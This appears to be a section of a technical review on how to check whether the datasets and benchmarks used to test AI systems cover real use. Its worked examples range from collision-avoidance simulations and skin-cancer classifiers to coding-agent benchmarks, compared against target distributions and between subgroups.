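A photograph does not come with a list of attributes, but engineers can write one by hand and label each image, as *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* proposes for environmental features. They can then count combinations as before. Newer methods look for groups automatically.

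*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses a general-purpose image model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, shortens the list, and groups pictures that have similar numbers and receive similar predictions. This version doesn't need the correct answers, so a hospital could run it on new, unlabelled scans. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested this kind of method by adding a vertical line, a tag, both or neither to chest X-rays. The method separated all four groups and found differences in accuracy that checking each mark alone had missed. But artificial marks are probably easier to separate than differences between real patients.

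A cluster also has no name, and a team that cannot tell what the pictures in a small cluster have in common does not know whom to recruit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may mean nothing to a doctor, and links its own groups to attributes that people can interpret.

Clustering has a more basic limit as a coverage check, because it can only group pictures that exist. The software library DataEval, which flags images with few similar neighbours in a collection, has the same limit. Either might pick out a single photograph of a dark-skinned palm, but neither could detect that there were none. Asudeh and colleagues' method can detect such a gap because it starts from a list of what the collection should contain.

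### Comparing test prompts with real use

For text, a language model's own internal features can serve as the list of attributes. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. They measured how strongly each feature responded to the questions in ten benchmarks. In the main analysis, 314 features were missing from all ten, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, compilers and computer security were among the least represented topics, which is plausible because none of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or security tool.

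The list cannot include a topic that the model does not represent. A language model also judged only 5 to 35 per cent of the listed features relevant to any one benchmark, so someone still has to decide which absences matter.

Records of real use give a more direct comparison. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled about 20,000 sessions with coding agents from June and July 2026 and had a language model label the 14,603 that involved code. Bug fixing made up 13.8 per cent of the requests with a task label, but 67.4 per cent of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. About 79 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks would have to change type to match the mix of tasks in real use.

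Shi and colleagues then selected 300 requests with a greedy method much like the one for filling gaps. At each step, it selects the request that most reduces the remaining shortfalls across six lists of labels, such as task type and user role. Only about 2 per cent of the selected requests would have to change type for an exact match. However, nearly half of the coding sessions had no task label. The published match also describes the 300 requests before screening for difficulty and feasibility cut them to 129. In addition, the method matches each list separately. If half of all requests came from students and half were for bug fixes, a selection in which no student asked for a bug fix could still match both lists.

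The prompts in a safety test should be compared with real attacks, since harmful prompts ought to differ from ordinary questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the test prompts differ from ordinary use, but not how closely they resemble real attacks. The paper reports no known large public collection of real attacks for that comparison.

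Teams without usage records often generate test prompts, which can mislead them even when the topics are right. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a deployed article search system. An expensive extra step using a language model seemed necessary for more than 90 per cent of synthetic queries, but was necessary for 27.8 per cent of real ones. Real users typed about seven words, often just the key phrase from the article they wanted, while the synthetic queries were 10 to 20 words long and used a wider vocabulary.

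*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) combines the sources. It labels every prompt by subject, type of task and complexity, so combinations can be counted again. It takes prompts from places where people ask such questions, adds expert-written ones for situations that seldom come up there, and fills the remaining gaps with synthetic ones. A team that does this should record where each prompt came from and compare the length and wording of synthetic prompts with those of real queries, because *The Coverage Illusion* found a difference that the labels for subject and task would not have revealed.

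## Checking coverage by comparing distributions and subgroup results

A dataset can contain every combination on a team's list and still have far too many examples of some and hardly any of others. To find these imbalances, the team has to decide what the proportions should be and compare the data with them. Even with the right proportions, the system may work worse for some groups than for others, so the team also needs to compare results between groups.

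### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers of machine-learning systems to check the spread of their data, which it calls completeness, and its proportions, which it calls representativeness. Developers can check completeness by dividing the operational design domain into boxes, each covering one range of every parameter, and counting the data points in each box. Representativeness here means that developers drew the data independently and from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test. It tells developers to settle their requirements before choosing a test, which makes it harder to justify a dataset after the fact.

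The guidance sets no minimum standard for representativeness, and its rules are still developing. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency is now moving towards domain-specific requirements.

### Three measures of mismatch

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures and pass marks that developers could use in the meantime. To see how the measures behave, suppose that 50 per cent of real encounters between aircraft happen while the pilot's own aircraft is cruising, 30 per cent while it is climbing and 20 per cent while it is descending. In a developer's simulated encounters, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

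Write $P_i$ for the target share of group $i$ and $Q_i$ for its share of the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when all the shares match. Here it is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or about 0.047.

The chi-squared test estimates whether chance could explain the mismatch. With $n$ encounters in $k$ groups, its statistic is

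$$\chi^2 = n\sum_i \frac{(Q_i - P_i)^2}{P_i},$$

which comes to $0.07n$ in the example. With three groups, a value above 5.99 fails the test at the usual 5 per cent level. Cramér's V removes the effect of the number of encounters:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}.$$

| Encounters | Chi-squared | Result of the test | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | Pass | 0.047 | 0.19 |
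| 100 | 7 | Fail | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 700 | Fail | 0.047 | 0.19 |

The shares are equally wrong in every row. The dataset with 50 encounters passes only because it is too small to rule out chance. A very large dataset can fail the test even when its shares are only slightly off. Few engineers would care if the shares were 50.5, 30 and 19.5 per cent, but chi-squared would be about 345 for 1.97 million encounters.

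Stefani and colleagues suggest these ranges for the other two measures. They describe them as engineering guidance rather than regulatory limits.

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The simulated encounters would therefore count as "excellent" on divergence and "good" on Cramér's V, even though they include only half as many descents as they should. Both ratings can stay the same when a small group has an even larger shortfall. If a group should make up 2 per cent of the data but makes up 0.2 per cent, nine-tenths of its examples are missing, yet the divergence is 0.028, still "excellent", and Cramér's V is 0.13, still "good". Both measures sum over all the data, so a small group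 has little influence on them. A team can avoid being misled by also publishing each group's observed share divided by its target share, which is 0.5 for the descents and 0.1 for the small group.

Divergence does become infinite when a group is missing altogether, because the formula then divides by zero. To keep it finite, Stefani and colleagues give each empty group a share of one in a million. If the simulations had 70 per cent cruising, 30 per cent climbing and no descents, the divergence would be 2.27 with that share and 3.65 with a share of one in a billion. Both values are clear failures, but the exact value depends partly on convention.

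### Results for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues recommend using records of real operations to find a target for each parameter. If none exist, engineers should turn to reference simulations, then to physical reasoning, and finally to expert judgement, and write down their reasons. The engineers then divide each parameter's range into bins and check that every bin contains at least one data point. They should rely on the two measures of mismatch only if every bin does.

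The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS and its counterpart HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn rather than climb or descend. They used existing simulation data, with 1.97 million rows for each system, and set the targets from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VerticalCAS* | | | |
| Difference in altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
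| Own rate of climb | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *HorizontalCAS* | | | |
| Distance to other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Bearing of other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Speed of other aircraft | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
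| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The chi-squared test rejected all eight, including time, which matched almost perfectly, so the researchers dropped the test. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but successive rows from one simulated flight are not.

A dataset can fail the comparison because the target distribution is wrong. Most of the altitude differences are within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target is a broad bell curve that extends to 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters also cluster at small differences, so the same data might have scored better against records of real flights. A pass can also be uninformative. Time to closest approach counts down steadily, so a simulator that records it at regular intervals will produce a flat distribution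 almost whatever the aircraft do.

The researchers based the HorizontalCAS domain partly on data from earlier simulations. Those simulations had kept the pilot's own speed constant, so the domain includes only one speed, 865 feet per second. Comparing the data with that domain cannot reveal that slower flights are missing.

The ratings for Cramér's V also depend on whether the formula divides by $k-1$. The formula the paper prints for this comparison omits this division, which would raise the result in the three-group example from 0.19 to 0.26, or "moderate". The published results appear to include it, since the paper reports a V of 0.02 for the distance parameter. For small mismatches, $\chi^2/n$ is roughly twice the divergence, so that V should be about 0.02 with the division and 0.22 without it.

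With 100 bins, the division makes V about ten times smaller, but the pass marks come from the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for the undivided version. Without the division, altitude would score 1.67, which clearly fails and agrees with its divergence, and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate". A developer who reports Cramér's V should therefore state the formula and the number of bins.

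### Combinations that separate checks miss

Each of these results concerns a single parameter. Suppose the pilot's aircraft should be climbing in half of the encounters and descending in the rest, and the other aircraft should be above it in half and below it in the rest. A dataset could meet both targets exactly, with a divergence of zero, even if the other aircraft was below in every climb and above in every descent. The two aircraft would then be moving apart vertically in every encounter, and the data would include no case of a pilot climbing towards another aircraft.

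Pairwise coverage, the count of value pairs described earlier, would reveal this gap. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to evaluate performance across all pairs of parameters. Stefani and colleagues put the combination check second, because any data that engineers add to correct the proportions will change which combinations are present. They describe the combination check but leave it to a separate paper.

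The two goals still conflict when the checks are done in this order. When engineers add rare combinations, they change the proportions and have to repeat the first check. If covering the rare cases takes many extra examples, the data may never match the target. One solution is to keep two test sets, one that follows the proportions of real flights and one that deliberately includes rare encounters.

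### Comparing results between groups

Even when the proportions match, a small group may have too few examples for a model to learn from, or its cases may be harder to classify. Measuring each group's results separately is the direct way to find out.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. This suggests that publicity helped, though nobody had measured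 those two companies' earlier systems in the same way. In 2022 Microsoft, one of the original three, announced that it would retire the feature. Better accuracy across groups would not have settled whether a face is a valid measure of gender.

Morales-Forero and colleagues turn such comparisons into a formal requirement, which they call predictive representativity. For a metric $M$, a group $S$ and the whole population $P$, it is

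$$\text{PR}_M(S) = M(S) - M(P).$$

A system meets the requirement if this difference stays within a tolerance that experts set for each metric. The researchers applied this requirement to their classifiers trained on HAM10000, in which dark skin is rare. The table gives the results of one classifier, ResNet50, on photographs from Bogotá, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Lighter skin (107 photographs) | Darker skin (58 photographs) |
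|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: cancers that the model flags | 70 of 79 (88.6%) | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
| Specificity: harmless spots that it clears | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 23 of 39 (59.0%) |
| Precision: flagged spots that are cancer | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |

Precision over all the photographs was 78.0 per cent, so the predictive representativity was about +12 points for lighter skin and −30 for darker skin. All five classifiers had lower precision on darker skin, and four also had lower sensitivity.

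The precision gap is far too large to be due to chance, but most of it comes from the difference in cancer rates between the two groups rather than from the classifier. In this test set, 74 per cent of the spots on lighter skin were cancerous, compared with 33 per cent on darker skin. When fewer spots are cancerous, a larger share of a model's positive results will be false. Even if ResNet50 had been as sensitive and specific on darker skin as on lighter skin, its precision there would have been only about 60 per cent. The difference in cancer rates therefore accounts for roughly seven-tenths of the gap.

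Low precision means many false alarms, but the paper interprets it as a danger that the model will miss cancers. Sensitivity measures missed cancers, and the gap in sensitivity is based on four missed cancers out of 19, which is too few to rule out chance. A study would need about 220 cancers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size. The concern about darker-skinned patients is reasonable, but this test is too small to confirm or dismiss it.

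One drawback of the definition is that a group making up most of the population largely determines the average, so its score can't differ much from it. Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem. Morales-Forero and colleagues also advise against training a model to minimise the differences, because the model could fit the peculiarities of one test set and work no better on other data.

### Choosing between more data and a different label

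A team that finds a gap still has to decide what to do about it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method that recommends a response based on a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error falls as the network trains on more records, and AEquity uses the shape of this error curve to estimate how many records the network needs to learn a group's data. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a group with a score of 8 needs twice as many records as one with a score of 7.

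| Pattern in the scores | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The groups differ under one label but less under another | Use the label with the smaller difference |
| Pooling the groups gives a score no higher than their separate scores | Collect balanced data from both |
| Pooling the groups gives a higher score | Collect more from the group that is harder to learn |

The researchers tested the first rule on the health-care data in which costs had understated Black patients' needs. With 1,024 patients and total cost as the label, the scores for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 39 per cent more records than the other. With chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore recommended using chronic illnesses, which the earlier study had also favoured.

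In a test on chest X-rays, collecting data as AEquity advised reduced the accuracy gap between Black and white patients by between 29 and 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis. These percentages don't show whether the model improved. For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, it clearly did, as its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap also narrowed, but the AUROC fell for both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients. With a newer type of model, a vision transformer, the method made no difference for four of the nine diagnoses and little difference for most of the others.

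Applying the rule for choosing labels also takes human judgement. In a national health survey, AEquity selected death within five years over death within one year as the label to predict, because the scores of Black and white participants were closer. But a hospital that wants to identify patients who may die this year needs a different label, even if the scores are further apart. Two groups can also be equally easy to learn under a label that is wrong for both.

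### A library of data-quality metrics

Teams that want to check several properties of medical data at once can choose from the 60 metrics in *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), which assigns them to 14 measurable aspects of quality, such as completeness, label noise and variety. Each metric has a card with its definition, uses and common pitfalls. Decision trees help a team choose metrics based on, for example, whether the team has a trusted reference measurement.

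They demonstrated the library on 21,837 heart recordings. One of the metrics is the Hill number, which can be read as the effective number of equally common groups. The form that fits their results is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is each group's share. The full dataset has almost equal numbers of men and women and scores 2.00. A subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women scores $1/(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)$, or 1.47. A much simpler metric, the age range, was 298 years because the publishers had replaced the ages of the oldest patients with 300 to protect their privacy.

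The library has no pass marks, and Becker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold could suit every use. For example, a Hill number of 2.00 means the sexes are equally common, which would be the wrong target for a disease that mostly affects men. The researchers also could not run some important checks. For example, most of the recordings had labels from only one person, so the researchers could not measure how often experts would disagree.

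### Repeating the checks after launch

Becker and colleagues advise teams to keep monitoring their data for changes. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning during use, but even a fixed model can become less accurate if its users change. In the earlier example, the skin tool was right for 60 per cent of a group that made up 2 per cent of patients and for 92 per cent of everyone else. If clinics in new areas adopt the tool and the group's share rises to 20 per cent, overall accuracy falls from 91.4 to 85.6 per cent.

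The health service could notice this without new diagnoses by comparing the old test data with its current patients as the target. The divergence would be 0.298, just inside the "moderate" range, and Cramér's V would be 0.45, which fails the check. The service should then collect more test cases from the group. Similarly, under EASA's aviation guidance, a function approved for one airport may need new approval for another.

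Some changes make the tool less accurate without changing the proportions of patients in each group. If a phone maker's update began to smooth skin in photographs, the tool would miss more cancers even though the mix of ages, skin tones and clinics stayed the same. Detecting this requires new photographs with reliable diagnoses, including photographs of spots the tool classified as harmless, because a clinic that follows up only the flagged spots won't find out which cancers the tool missed.
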